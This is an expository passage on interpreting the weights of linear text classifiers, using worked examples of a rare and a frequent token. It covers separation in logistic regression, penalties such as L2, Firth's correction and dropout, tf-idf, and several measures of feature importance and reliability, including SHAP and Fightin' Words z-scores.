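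The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious about it. One participant using the GAM saw the jump, could not explain it and decided that it "makes sense" because the plot showed it so clearly. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

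A plain linear model might have been less useful here. With a single weight for age, it could not have shown a jump at 38, and the faulty data would only have changed the slope.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Fewer than 6 per cent could accurately describe what the score axis meant on any of the three kinds of plot, and about half did not understand it at all. For some participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model but about as willing as the others to deploy it.

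In the same survey, however, people using the GAM answered questions about the plots more accurately than people using SHAP and found the task less demanding. Those who read the plots more accurately were also less willing to deploy the model, which was appropriate because the data contained planted errors.

More recent evidence is less direct because it does not come from linear models. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how well people could predict an artificial classifier's decisions after seeing explanations of varying accuracy. More accurate explanations did not always improve people's predictions. With fully correct explanations, more people could state the classifier's rule, but only some became good at predicting its decisions. Exact explanations are one of the main advantages of a linear model, and this result suggests that they may help users less than we would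 expect.

### Are size and presentation to blame?

A defender of linear models can reply that these findings count against large or badly presented models. Showing the weights made the apartment model easier to predict when there were two of them and harder when there were eight. In an earlier trial of the third experiment, people who could see two weights began to price new apartments more like the model before they saw its prediction, probably because they had learned the weights. A short warning removed most of the harm from showing the weights. Kaur's participants also did better with the simpler kind of model.

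The reply is right about presentation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until they want to see them. None of these changes would require a different model.

A defender of linear models cannot attribute these failures to model size alone. In the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model, people who saw the weights were still worse at correcting its mistakes unless they got the warning. Sparse scoring models are easier to work through by hand, but their users could overlook an unusual case in the same way.

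Blaming size also means giving up on interpreting large text models. No screen can usefully show 50,000 weights, so someone has to choose a few to show, often the largest.

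## How a rare token can get a large weight, or a small one

A sceptic can object that listing the words with the largest weights is an obvious way to summarise a text model but close to the worst. On this view, the words at the top of the list tend to occur in very few documents, so they have little influence across the dataset and their weights are unreliable. If the sceptic is right, words that have large weights by accident of the sample displace the words that drive most predictions.

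Whether this happens depends on how training sets the weight of a rare word. For example, in an invented set of 10,000 documents, half are positive and half are negative. A rare token, R, occurs in 3 documents, all positive. A frequent token, F, occurs in 300, of which 240 are positive. To keep the arithmetic simple, each token has its own logistic regression, with one present-or-absent feature and the constant fixed at zero.

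A document without the token then has a score of zero whatever the weight, so only the n documents that contain the token affect the fit. If k of them are positive and σ is the sigmoid, training looks for the weight w that maximises

k ln σ(w) + (n − k) ln(1 − σ(w))

The slope of this expression is k − nσ(w), the actual number of positive documents minus the number the model predicts. For F, the slope is zero when σ(w) = 240/300 = 0.8, which gives a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. The standard error is 1/√(nσ(1 − σ)) = 1/√48, or 0.14, so F's weight is fairly reliable.

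R has no best weight. The slope for R is 3 − 3σ(w), which is positive for every w because σ never reaches 1. Raising the weight from 5 to 6 raises the probability of a positive label in each of the three documents from 0.993 to 0.998, and each further increase raises it slightly. Without a penalty, R's weight grows as long as training continues.

### Separation and what software reports

Statisticians call this situation separation. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) distinguish two forms. Separation is complete if some set of weights gives every positive example a score above zero and every negative example a score below zero. It is quasi-complete if no set of weights does this, but some set gives a score of exactly zero to some examples and puts the rest on the correct side, as happens here with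 the 9,997 documents that lack R. Albert and Anderson (1984) proved that logistic regression has at least one infinite weight if and only if the data are separated in one of these ways.

Adding more tokens to the model would not stop R's weight from growing. Whatever the other weights are, a higher weight on R improves the model's fit to the three documents that contain R and does not change its predictions for the others. A large vocabulary can also produce complete separation. If every document contains a word that occurs in no other document, the model can get all 10,000 labels right using those words alone.

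Software can't print an infinite weight, so it prints the value it had reached when it stopped. The usual fitting algorithm, Newton's method, would move R's weight from 0 to 2 in the first step and add about 1 in each later step. The weight would be 16.2 after 15 steps and 26.2 after 25. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, a study of sample sizes in medical statistics, calls such estimates "rather arbitrary" because they depend on settings such as the program's convergence criterion.

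*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) shows how confusing the output can be, using a survey about trips to Lake Somerville in Texas. Everyone in the survey who had paid the lake's annual fee had also visited it. The software stopped after 15 steps and reported a weight of 15.98 for the fee, which multiplies the odds of a visit by about 8.7 million. It also reported a standard error of 602.91 and a p value of 0.98. A reader who looked only at the weight would think the fee overwhelmingly important, but the p value might lead them to drop it from the model.

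R shows why the test fails. The standard error of its weight is 1/√(3σ(1 − σ)), which is close to e^(w/2)/√3 when w is large. At a weight of 16, this is about 1,700. As training continues, the weight rises by about 1 per step while the standard error grows exponentially, so the ratio of the weight to its standard error approaches zero. The same would happen if R appeared in 300 documents and all of them were positive.

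Kosmidis and Firth found this in a model of basketball results from late 2014, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The software estimated the team's strength at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. The standard test showed no evidence of a difference between the two teams, although San Antonio had won 13 of its 17 games.

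The standard significance test, which compares a weight with its standard error, would remove R from a list of significant words. But it would also remove the lake fee and the 76ers, where the pattern is almost certainly real. The test can't distinguish between the two main causes of separation named in *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*, which are a strong effect and a shortage of information, for example because a yes-or-no feature is rarely present.

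### How often chance produces a token like R

Three positive documents out of three could easily be luck. If a token has no connection with the label, each document that contains it is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all three have the same label with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4. Among 10,000 unconnected tokens that each occur in three documents, about 2,500 would occur only in documents with the same label, and their unpenalised weights would be infinite.

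Chance has much less effect on the weights of tokens as common as F. If 10,000 unconnected tokens each occurred in 300 documents, about two-thirds of their weights would be within 0.12 of zero, and probably none would be as far from zero as 0.5. F's weight of 1.39 is far larger than chance could plausibly produce.

Simulations of dose-finding trials show a similar dependence on sample size. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) reports 10,000 simulations under the null hypothesis, so any separation arose by chance. Complete separation occurred in 18.02 per cent of simulations with 49 participants, 3.36 per cent with 98, and none with 490.

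Most words in a text are like the smallest trials. *Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2025) illustrates this with the words of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which roughly follow Zipf's law. Under this law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

Suppose a collection has 50,000 different words and the least frequent one occurs once. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is then 50,000 divided by its rank. Words ranked after 25,000 have a frequency below 2, so half the vocabulary occurs only once. By the same reasoning, a sixth of it occurs twice and a twelfth three times.

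A word that occurs once can appear under only one label. A word that occurs in two documents appears under only one label by chance half the time, and a word in three documents does so a quarter of the time. If each occurrence is in a different document, adding these up over all frequencies gives about 30,700 words, or 61 per cent of the vocabulary, that appear under only one label. The real share could be higher, because a rare word often occurs several times in the same document.

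Even if no word had any connection with the label, an unpenalised fit of each word alone would produce about 30,700 infinite weights, half of them positive. The top twenty would be whichever of these the software happened to push furthest. R might be a real sign of a positive document, but about 520 unconnected words would also have three positive documents out of three, so we couldn't pick R out by its weight.

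More data helps less than you might expect. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a dataset with about 5.5 million observations and only 37 features. With text, every new batch of documents also brings new words. In *Confidence-Weighted Linear Classification*, Dredze, Crammer and Pereira (2008) used a million product reviews with 13,460,254 different features (single words and pairs of neighbouring words), many of which occurred only once.

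Political scientists had the same problem when they compared the vocabularies of rival parties. A common measure, the log-odds ratio, compares the odds of a word in one party's speeches with its odds in the other's. It is closely related to the unpenalised weight of a token fitted alone, which is ln(k/(n − k)). *Weighted log odds ratio*, an online tutorial, notes that the words with the highest ratios are often obscure, because the ratios of rare words vary more from sample to sample and the measure doesn't correct for this.

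The tutorial describes a common response to this problem, leaving out words that occur fewer than, say, ten times. In the Zipf example, this would leave 5,000 words, of which only one or two would occur with a single label by chance alone. The cut-off therefore removes nearly all the accidental infinite weights, but it also removes 90 per cent of the vocabulary, including R, whether or not R means anything.

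The tutorial presents *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), which recommends a gentler approach based on shrinkage and regularisation and tries it on US Senate speeches. This approach moves estimates based on little evidence a long way towards a neutral value, but barely moves well-supported ones.

### An L2 penalty can reverse the order

An L2 penalty has this effect on R and F. Add (λ/2)w² to the loss, where the ½ is there only to tidy the algebra. The best weight then satisfies

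k − nσ(w) = λw

The left side is the pull of the documents on the weight, and the right side is the pull of the penalty back towards zero. When the weight is zero, the documents pull with a strength of 240 − 150 = 90 for F but only 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for R. The penalty charges both tokens at the same rate, so it holds R back far more. Solving the equation numerically gives these weights:

| Penalty λ | Weight of R | Weight of F |
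| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No finite value | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | 4.24 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 2.43 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.16 |

With a weak penalty, R's weight is still much larger than F's. The two weights are equal, at about 1.37, when λ is about 0.44, and above that F's is larger. Analysts usually choose the λ that gives the best predictions on documents held back from training, so the order of the list is a side effect of that choice.

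This weakens the sceptic's objection, because nearly everyone who trains a large text model uses some penalty, and a strong enough one puts F where a reader would expect it. But λ = 1 isn't strong enough to keep words from getting on the list by chance. A token that occurs in seven documents with the same label gets a weight of 1.39, just above F's. If none of the 50,000 words in the Zipf example had any connection with the label, about 27 of them would still get weights larger in size than F's 1.36, enough to fill a list of twenty. Words that occur once or twice no longer reach the top, but slightly more common ones do.

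At λ = 10, a token would need the same label in 49 documents to match F, which would almost never happen by chance. But R's weight also falls to 0.14, so R will barely affect the model's prediction even if it is a real and almost infallible sign of a positive document. A strong penalty can't distinguish R from tokens that resemble it by chance either, so it shrinks all their weights.

### Scaling rare words up

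Many text models use tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency) values instead of a plain 1 for tokens that are present. Tf-idf gives rare tokens larger values. In a common version, a token that occurs once in a document gets the value ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the token. R's value is ln(10,000/3), or 8.11, and F's is ln(10,000/300), or 3.51.

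If the token's value is v, its per-occurrence effect on the score is u = vw, and the equation for the best weight becomes

k − nσ(u) = (λ/v²)u

This is the earlier equation with u in place of w and the penalty divided by v². For R, v² is about 66, so a λ of 1 restrains R's effect only as much as a λ of 0.015 would without the scaling. For F, v² is about 12.

With λ = 1, the solutions are:

| Token | Value when present | Listed weight | Per-occurrence effect |
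| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | 8.11 | 0.48 | 3.90 |
| F | 3.51 | 0.39 | 1.38 |

Tf-idf puts R back in first place. The two weights look similar, but each occurrence of R moves the score nearly three times as far as each occurrence of F. Many systems also rescale each document's vector of values to length 1, so a token's effect varies from one document to the next.

The scaling is based on the assumption that rare words are informative. *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi, Hazan and Singer, 2011) uses the same idea to motivate a training method for finding "very predictive but rarely seen features". But tf-idf scaling did not improve the results of the experiments in *Confidence-Weighted Linear Classification for Text Categorization* (Crammer, Dredze and Pereira, 2012).

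### Firth's correction

Statisticians treat separation with a penalty that David Firth proposed in 1993 to reduce the bias of logistic regression, whose weights tend to be too far from zero in small samples. The penalty adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the quantity that training maximises. This matrix measures how precisely the data determine the weights, so the added term falls without limit as a weight goes to infinity.

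For one token with the constant fixed at zero, the matrix is the single number nσ(1 − σ). Half its logarithm adds ½ ln σ(w) + ½ ln(1 − σ(w)) and a constant that makes no difference. This has the same form as the terms for the documents, so Firth's correction is equivalent to adding half a positive document and half a negative one. The weight becomes

w = ln((k + ½)/(n − k + ½))

For F, the extra documents hardly matter, and the weight is 1.38. For R, the weight is ln(3.5/0.5) = ln 7, or 1.95, with a standard error of 1.75. Firth's correction has made R's weight finite, and the standard error correctly suggests that the weight could easily be zero or negative. But R still ranks above F, as does every unconnected token that happens to have three positive documents out of three.

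The correction does not assume that rare features are more or less useful than common ones. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the corrected weights are always finite, and that the correction moves the predicted probabilities towards one half. They also warn that intervals based on the corrected standard errors can miss a very large true weight, because the method's estimates have a maximum size for a fixed set of inputs.

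The correction is also usually better than collecting more observations until the data are no longer separated. *Bring More Data!* compares the two strategies and finds that both perform adequately, but collecting more data is relatively inefficient. Medical researchers often can't find more patients with a rare condition. *Aggregation-Sensitive Mortality Associations and Firth Penalized Logistic Regression After Hip Fracture Surgery* is one study that used the correction because some of its categories contained few patients or few deaths.

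The proof that the weights are finite may not apply to large text models, because it requires that no feature is an exact combination of others. "Hong" and "Kong" break this condition if they always occur together, and so does any model with more features than documents. With 50,000 tokens and 10,000 documents, the determinant is zero for every set of weights, so its logarithm doesn't exist. Fitting such a model would require a smaller vocabulary or a different penalty.

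### Training methods that favour rare features

Machine learning researchers have often worried about the opposite problem, that training gives rare words too little weight. Dredze, Crammer and Pereira studied online learning, in which a program reads one document at a time and adjusts the weights after each. A word's weight changes only when the word occurs, so rare words get fewer adjustments than common ones.

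They illustrate this with two book reviews. The first is positive and contains "liked" and "author". After several such reviews, "liked" has a suitable positive weight and "author" has a weight near zero. The second review is negative, and its writer liked the author but found the book dull. An ordinary update lowers the weights of "liked" and "dull" by the same amount, which makes the weight of "liked" less accurate and doesn't lower the weight of "dull" enough.

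Confidence-weighted learning stores a variance for each weight as well as the weight itself. The variance starts high and falls as the program updates the weight. Each update is proportional to the variance, so if "dull" has a variance of 1 and "liked" has a variance of 0.01, the weight on "dull" moves 100 times as far. The variances also show an analyst which weights the program has had little chance to adjust, which a plain list of weights doesn't. A variance here isn't a standard error, though, because the method sets how fast it shrinks, and the variance stays the same when a document needs no update.

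In tests on twelve text classification tasks, the method's main version made fewer errors than a standard online method on every task, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. The later paper by Crammer and colleagues gives some evidence for the assumption behind the method. They ranked the features of a collection of product reviews by how much information each carried about the label, and most of the predictive ones were relatively rare. Some of those rare features could have ranked high by chance, as in the Zipf example. The lower error rates on test documents are better evidence, since weights that only reflect chance associations in the training data would not improve predictions on new documents.

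After a single pass through the data, confidence-weighted learning was more than one percentage point more accurate than the standard online method on a million product reviews, but less accurate on about 800,000 Reuters news stories. The reviews had 13 distinct features for every document and the news stories only 0.36, so a typical feature occurred much more often in the news stories. Crammer and colleagues suggest that their method may have an advantage when many features occur only once, and that it may have overfitted the news stories.

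AdaGrad, the method of Duchi, Hazan and Singer, gives each weight its own step size. It divides each step by the square root of the sum of that weight's squared slopes so far, including the current one. If the slopes are similar in size, a token's first occurrence moves its weight by the full step η, and its 300th moves it by η/√300, or about 0.06η. If R first occurs in the same document as F's 300th occurrence, R's weight moves about 17 times as far as F's.

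In an example from Duchi and colleagues, each document contains a single feature, and the features appear in rotation. AdaGrad sets each weight correctly the first time its feature occurs. Ordinary gradient descent, whose steps shrink during training, moves the hundredth feature's weight only a tenth of the way to its correct value. The example favors AdaGrad because the label at a feature's first occurrence always indicates the correct weight. For a word unrelated to the label, the same large first step would fit noise.

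With an L2 penalty, AdaGrad and ordinary gradient descent reach the same weights if both run to convergence, because the objective has a single minimum. With λ = 1, R's weight ends up at 0.88 either way. AdaGrad's step sizes affect the final weights when the program reads each document only once, when someone stops training early, or when there is no penalty and R's weight never converges.

Dropout favours rare features through the objective itself, so running it for longer doesn't remove the effect. During training, the program deletes each feature at random with a fixed probability δ, which discourages the model from relying on any one of them. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) shows that for logistic regression this is roughly the same as adding a penalty. For a single present-or-absent token, the penalty is

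½ × δ/(1 − δ) × nσ(1 − σ) × w²

This penalty depends on n, unlike an L2 penalty. For the same weight, F's penalty is 100 times R's because F occurs in 100 times as many documents. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) also finds, without using the approximation, that dropout penalises the weights of rare features less than those of frequent ones.

For R alone, dropout doesn't stop the weight from going to infinity. As w grows, σ(1 − σ) shrinks faster than w² grows, so the penalty eventually falls towards zero. That could be useful if R is a real signal. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* tested such a case, with 50 informative features that were each active 4 per cent of the time and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always active. Dropout predicted better than an L2 penalty, as the researchers expected from the test's design.

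The sceptic is therefore right that a rare word can top the list based on only three documents, but rarity alone doesn't put it there. With the same 10,000 documents, R's per-occurrence effect can be 0.14 with a strong L2 penalty, 1.95 with Firth's correction, 3.90 with tf-idf and a moderate L2 penalty, or unlimited with no penalty. F's effect stays between 1.16 and 1.39 across the same four procedures. A reader can't interpret R's position in a list of weights without knowing how the model was trained.

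## How to take frequency into account

There are two ways to adjust a misleading list of weights for how common each token is. One estimates the token's influence across the dataset, and the other estimates how reliable its weight is. The results can differ, because a common word such as "also" may have a very reliable weight that is close to zero, and therefore hardly any influence.

R and F, the rare and frequent tokens from the invented collection, illustrate both. With the weakest L2 penalty in the earlier comparison, R has a weight of 4.24 and F has 1.39, so one occurrence of R multiplies the odds of a positive label by 69 and one occurrence of F multiplies them by 4. R appears in 3 of the 10,000 documents and F in 300, so their activation frequencies p are 0.0003 and 0.03.

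### How far a token moves the score

The simplest measure of influence multiplies the weight by the activation frequency. A present-or-absent token contributes w in a fraction p of the documents and nothing in the rest, so its average contribution is pw. The absolute value of this average, p|w|, is 0.0013 for R and 0.042 for F.

Multiplying a feature's weight by its frequency p gives its "level importance", a measure from Achen's *Interpreting and using regression* (1982). *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) defines it as the raw coefficient times the feature's mean, which is p for a feature coded 1 when present and 0 when absent.

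*In the quest for economic significance* (Holgersson, Norman and Tavassoli, 2013) applies this measure to the incomes of 3,037 poor children in Mexican cities. The model predicts the logarithm of a child's income. The coefficient on an hour of work per week is about 30 times the coefficient on one unit of family income, but family incomes run to over a thousand units. When each coefficient is multiplied by its feature's mean, the two features contribute almost equally to the average log income, 0.44 and 0.43. Age contributes most, 2.43 out of 5.30, or 46 per cent.

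That percentage is less meaningful than it looks because it depends on arbitrary zero points. Age is counted from zero, although the youngest child in the data was six. Because the outcome is log income, counting income in centavos instead of pesos would add 4.6 to it for every child and lower age's share to 25 per cent. Tokens have fewer of these problems, because the absence of a word is a natural zero and the score is in log-odds.

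But p|w| still overstates the influence of very common tokens. If "film" has a weight of 1 and occurs in 95 per cent of film reviews, its average contribution is 0.95, which acts almost entirely like a second constant. Subtracting this average from the token's contribution to each review shows how much "film" distinguishes one review from another.

SHAP, the tool that some of Kaur's data scientists used, does this for linear models. According to SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model is

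w × (x − average of x)

if the features are independent. A token that is present therefore gets w(1 − p), and an absent token gets −wp. To find the average size over the whole collection, weight each value by how often it occurs:

p × |w|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |w|p = 2p(1 − p)|w|

The result is 0.0025 for R, 0.081 for F and only 0.095 for "film". It can also be interpreted without SHAP as the average gap that the token creates between the scores of two documents drawn at random, because exactly one of them contains the token with probability 2p(1 − p).

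The two halves of the sum are equal, so half of a token's mean absolute SHAP value comes from documents that don't contain it. According to the commentary on the software's film review example, a missing word, such as "bad", often matters as much as one that is present. This is reasonable for a common word, since readers would notice its absence from a long review. For R, half the total comes from the three documents that contain it and half from the 9,997 that don't, each of which gets −0.0013.

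Another option is to standardise the weight by multiplying it by the feature's standard deviation. For a present-or-absent token this gives |w|√(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the token's contribution to the score, which is 0.073 for R and 0.237 for F. If the features are uncorrelated, the variance of the score is the sum of their squared standardised weights, as Grömping shows for linear regression, so each feature's share of the variance is its own squared standardised weight.

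This is Achen's dispersion importance. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, uses the same division and classes SHAP as a measure of level importance. The mean absolute SHAP value doesn't fit neatly in that category because, like the standardised weight, it is zero for a token that occurs in every document.

Holgersson and colleagues found that the choice of measure can change which feature ranks first. In their data, age ranked first on level importance, but family income ranked first on the standardised weight, the t-statistic and the rise in squared error when they left a feature out. They conclude that no measure is better in general, because different measures suit different questions.

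### What the model loses without the token

These measures don't account for whether the score is right. A feature can change many scores without improving any predictions, so a fourth measure of influence is how much removing the feature increases the model's loss.

Without R, each document that contains it has a score of zero and a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. With R's weight of 4.24, the loss on a positive document is 0.014. Removing R therefore raises the total training loss by 3 × 0.679, or 2.04. F predicts the wrong class for about 60 of its 300 documents, but it reduces their total loss from 207.9 to 150.1, so removing it raises the loss by 57.8. By this measure, F is 28 times as important as R.

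People can also shuffle a feature instead of removing it. Coleman describes this method for random forests, which combine many decision trees. It randomly reassigns the feature's values among observations and measures how much the squared error rises on observations not used to train a tree. Coleman notes that this increase isn't the same as the improvement due to having the feature in the model.

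R and F show why. Shuffling removes R from three positive documents, but also adds it to three documents chosen at random, about half of them negative. A weight of 4.24 greatly increases the loss on a negative document, so the expected rise in loss is 6.4 for R instead of 2.04, and 125 for F instead of 57.8. F is now only 20 times as important as R, because shuffling counts mistakes R would cause on documents where it doesn't actually occur.

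A more serious problem with training loss is that training fitted R's weight to the same three documents we are using to judge it, so R is bound to look helpful. Suppose R is unrelated to the label, and half of the new documents with R are negative. The loss on a negative document is 4.25, so the average loss on documents with R is 2.13, well above the 0.693 the model would have without it. Over three new documents, R would raise the expected total loss by 4.3, about twice what it saved in training.

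R reduces the loss on new documents only if at least 84 per cent of those that contain it are positive. The threshold for F is only 66 per cent, and 80 per cent of the training documents that contain F were positive, so F is very likely to keep reducing the loss.

Loss on new documents is the best single measure if the aim is accurate prediction, since it penalises a large weight that reflects chance. But it is hard to estimate for rare tokens, where it is most needed. If an analyst holds back 2,500 documents for testing, R will appear in fewer than one of them on average, with a 47 per cent chance of appearing in none.

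### How far to trust the weight

The usual measure of reliability is the weight divided by its standard error. Using the earlier formula for the standard error, 1/√(nσ(1 − σ)), which leaves out the small penalty, the ratio is 4.24/4.88 = 0.87 for R and 1.39/0.144 = 9.6 for F. We can conclude very little from R's low ratio, because a feature with a real link to the label can also have a low ratio, as the basketball team that lost every game did.

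Resampling seems to avoid this problem because it needs no formula for the standard error. An analyst repeatedly draws 10,000 documents at random from the original 10,000, allowing repeats, and retrains the model on each sample. The spread of a token's weights across the retrained models indicates how much its weight would vary in fresh samples.

For R, however, resampling is misleading. About 5 per cent of the resamples contain no document with R, so its weight there is zero. In the rest, every document with R is positive, because all three in the collection are. The weight is 3.4 if R occurs once and 4.9 if it occurs seven times. A 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 0 to about 4.9 and excludes negative weights, although a fresh sample could easily include negative documents with R. Reporting that 3 out of 3 documents with R are positive would be more informative than this interval.

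The measures of influence are also estimates, since they include the estimated weight. Coleman recommends using this kind of resampling, called bootstrapping, to put intervals around measures of importance. For a token like R, those intervals would have the same fault.

### Fightin' Words

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn's work on Senate speeches deals with reliability by combining a standard error with a prior, which acts like extra text added to the data. For a word that two parties use y₁ and y₂ times, in speeches with n₁ and n₂ words in total, they calculate

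δ = ln[(y₁ + α)/(n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α)/(n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Here α is the number of imaginary uses of the word added to each party's speech, and α₀ is the total number of imaginary words added. The variance of δ is approximately

1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)

and they rank words by the z-score, which is δ divided by the square root of this variance.

The prior is "informative" because α, the number of imaginary uses it adds for each word, is proportional to how common the word is in general. "Fightin' Words" took these proportions from Senate speeches on many topics and added the equivalent of 500 words per party per day. A rare word gets a fraction of an imaginary use, which is enough to make its log-odds ratio finite, while a common word gets many, which pull small differences between the parties towards zero.

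For R and F, suppose each document has 100 words and contains a token at most once, so the positive and negative halves have 500,000 words each. If the prior adds 100,000 words to each half in the same proportions as the collection, then α is 0.3 for R and 30 for F. R's log-odds ratio is ln(3.3/0.3) = ln 11, or 2.40, and its z-score is 1.26. F's log-odds ratio is ln(270/90) = ln 3, or 1.10, and its z-score is 9.0. F therefore has a much larger z-score than R, even though R's log-odds ratio is still larger.

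Monroe and colleagues compared several rankings of the words that Democrats and Republicans used in Senate speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000.

| Ranking by | Words near the top |
| --- | --- |
| Difference in the share of each party's words | Democratic "to", "my" and "for"; Republican "the", "of" and "not" |
| Log-odds ratio, with a little added to each count | Obscure words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese" |
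| z-score without the informative prior | Words about women's rights or about babies, but also "the", "of" and "be" |
| z-score with the informative prior | Similar, but "alive", "infant" and "brutal" replace several function words |

The log-odds ratio favours rare words, while the difference in shares favours common ones, because their shares vary most in absolute terms from sample to sample. Monroe and colleagues reject two popular ways of fixing these lists. Deleting function words would remove "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and would move "Senate" up the list merely because it is common. Setting a minimum frequency tends to fill the list with words just above the cut-off. They suspect this happened in a well-known list of the American baby names that best signal educated parents, which included only names that occurred at least ten times.

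They also tested multiplying a word's score by its frequency, as political scientists had done when using word scores to place documents on a left–right scale. The unmultiplied scores put obscure words at the top. The multiplied scores had a correlation of more than 0.998 with the difference in shares, the measure that had put "the" and "to" at the top. Multiplying by frequency can show how much each word affects a set of scores, but not whether the word's own score is due to chance, and this limitation applies to p|w| too.

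The evidence that the z-scores are better rests partly on judgement, since Monroe and colleagues mostly assess a list by whether its words make sense. They explain "bankruptcy", which looks like an accident, by pointing out that a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop abortion clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to avoid fines. Their stronger evidence comes from speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no party differences. In those speeches, a related method that sets most differences to exactly zero found only a handful of very slightly partisan words.

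Their method also considers each word separately and predicts word use from party, so its z-scores don't measure how reliable the weights are in a model that predicts party from all the words together.

Software now makes this ranking easy to produce. *Distinguishing words*, a guide to the program topica, treats a z-score above 1.96 in absolute value as roughly significant at the 95 per cent level. That threshold suits a single word chosen in advance, but among 5,000 fairly common words with no connection to either group, about 250 would pass it by chance.

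### Why the measures disagree

The measures give F very different leads over R:

| Measure | What it describes | R | F | F ÷ R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | Effect of one occurrence on the score | 4.24 | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| p × weight | Average contribution to a document | 0.0013 | 0.042 | 33 |
| 2p(1 − p) × weight | Average gap between two documents' scores | 0.0025 | 0.081 | 32 |
| √(p(1 − p)) × weight | Spread of the contributions | 0.073 | 0.237 | 3.2 |
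| Rise in training loss, token removed | Help in fitting the training labels | 2.04 | 57.8 | 28 |
| Rise in training loss, token shuffled | Cost of putting the token in the wrong documents | 6.4 | 125 | 20 |
| Weight ÷ standard error | Evidence that the weight isn't zero | 0.87 | 9.6 | 11 |
| z-score with informative prior | Evidence of a difference in word use | 1.26 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

For a rare token, the mean absolute contribution is proportional to p and the standardised weight to √p, which is why F's lead is about ten times as large on the first measure as on the second. A standard deviation squares the contributions before averaging them, so a few large contributions count for more than many small ones. A token with three times the weight of another needs about a third of the other's frequency to match it on mean absolute contribution, but only about a ninth to match it on standardised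 weight.

This can change which feature ranks higher, as well as the size of the gap. Suppose the same model scores a new collection in which R occurs in 50 documents out of 10,000 and F still occurs in 300. R now has the larger standardised weight, 0.299 against 0.237, but F has the larger mean absolute contribution, 0.081 against 0.042. R spreads the scores out more, while F moves a typical document's score further. Someone looking for the words behind the model's most extreme scores has good reason to prefer the standardised weight, and someone describing its ordinary behaviour should prefer the mean absolute contribution.

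The standardised weight and the ratio of a weight to its standard error (the t-statistic) are easy to confuse because both grow with √p. In ordinary linear regression they can rank features the same way. Bauer College of Business' *Which variables have the biggest effect?* gives a proof based on a 1994 article by the statistician Johan Bring. It standardises each coefficient using only the variation that the other features don't account for, and shows that one feature has a larger standardised effect than another exactly when its t-statistic is larger.

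Even so, a t-statistic depends on the number of documents, so it doesn't measure influence. With ten times as many documents and the same proportions, F's t-statistic would rise from 9.6 to about 30, while its standardised weight would stay at 0.237. In a large enough collection, a word with a negligible effect can be highly significant. Kellogg School of Management's *(The Significance Levels of the) t-Ratios vs. Beta-Weights* recommends the t-ratio for deciding whether to take a feature into account when predicting an individual case, and the standardised weight, or beta-weight, for explaining variation across a population.

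### Which documents should we count?

Every measure of influence here includes p, so it depends on the dataset as well as the model. *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (King, 1986), a guide to common mistakes in political science, treats this as a reason to avoid standardised coefficients. King fits a line to three points and gets a slope of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. He then adds a fourth point, exactly on the line but far from the others. The slope stays the same, but the standardised coefficient rises to 0.98 because the feature now varies more.

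King is right that this would mislead anyone who wants to know only how the feature relates to the outcome. But the change is correct for measuring dataset-level influence, since a feature that varies more accounts for more of the variation in the scores. It would be a mistake, however, to report the standardised coefficient as a property of the model alone.

The two corrections may also need frequencies from different datasets. Influence depends on how often a token occurs where people use the model, while reliability depends on how often it occurred in training. If R occurs in 500 out of 10,000 documents on a specialist website, its mean absolute contribution there is 0.40, five times F's contribution in the original collection. But R's weight was still estimated from only three training documents. Someone who counted frequencies only on the website would see R as the model's most important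 token and would not know that its weight might be an accident.

The same questions arise in recent work on language models, where the features aren't words. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to describe another network's internal activity with a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, these features often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a particular token or a grammatical pattern. Researchers can fit a linear model to these features, as they would to a bag of words.

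*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) looks for features that distinguish two kinds of text. It standardises each feature, keeps the 16 to 256 features whose averages differ most between the two classes, and fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of each weight instead of its square. It then ranks the features by the size of their weights. Because the weights are standardised, the ranking takes frequency into account, though it doesn't list frequencies separately.

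The paper also notes that such weights are biased and depend on how many features the model includes, so it ranks each feature by its median position across the fits. This favours features that rank highly regardless of model size. But repeated fits to the same texts can't show whether a feature would rank highly in a new sample of texts.

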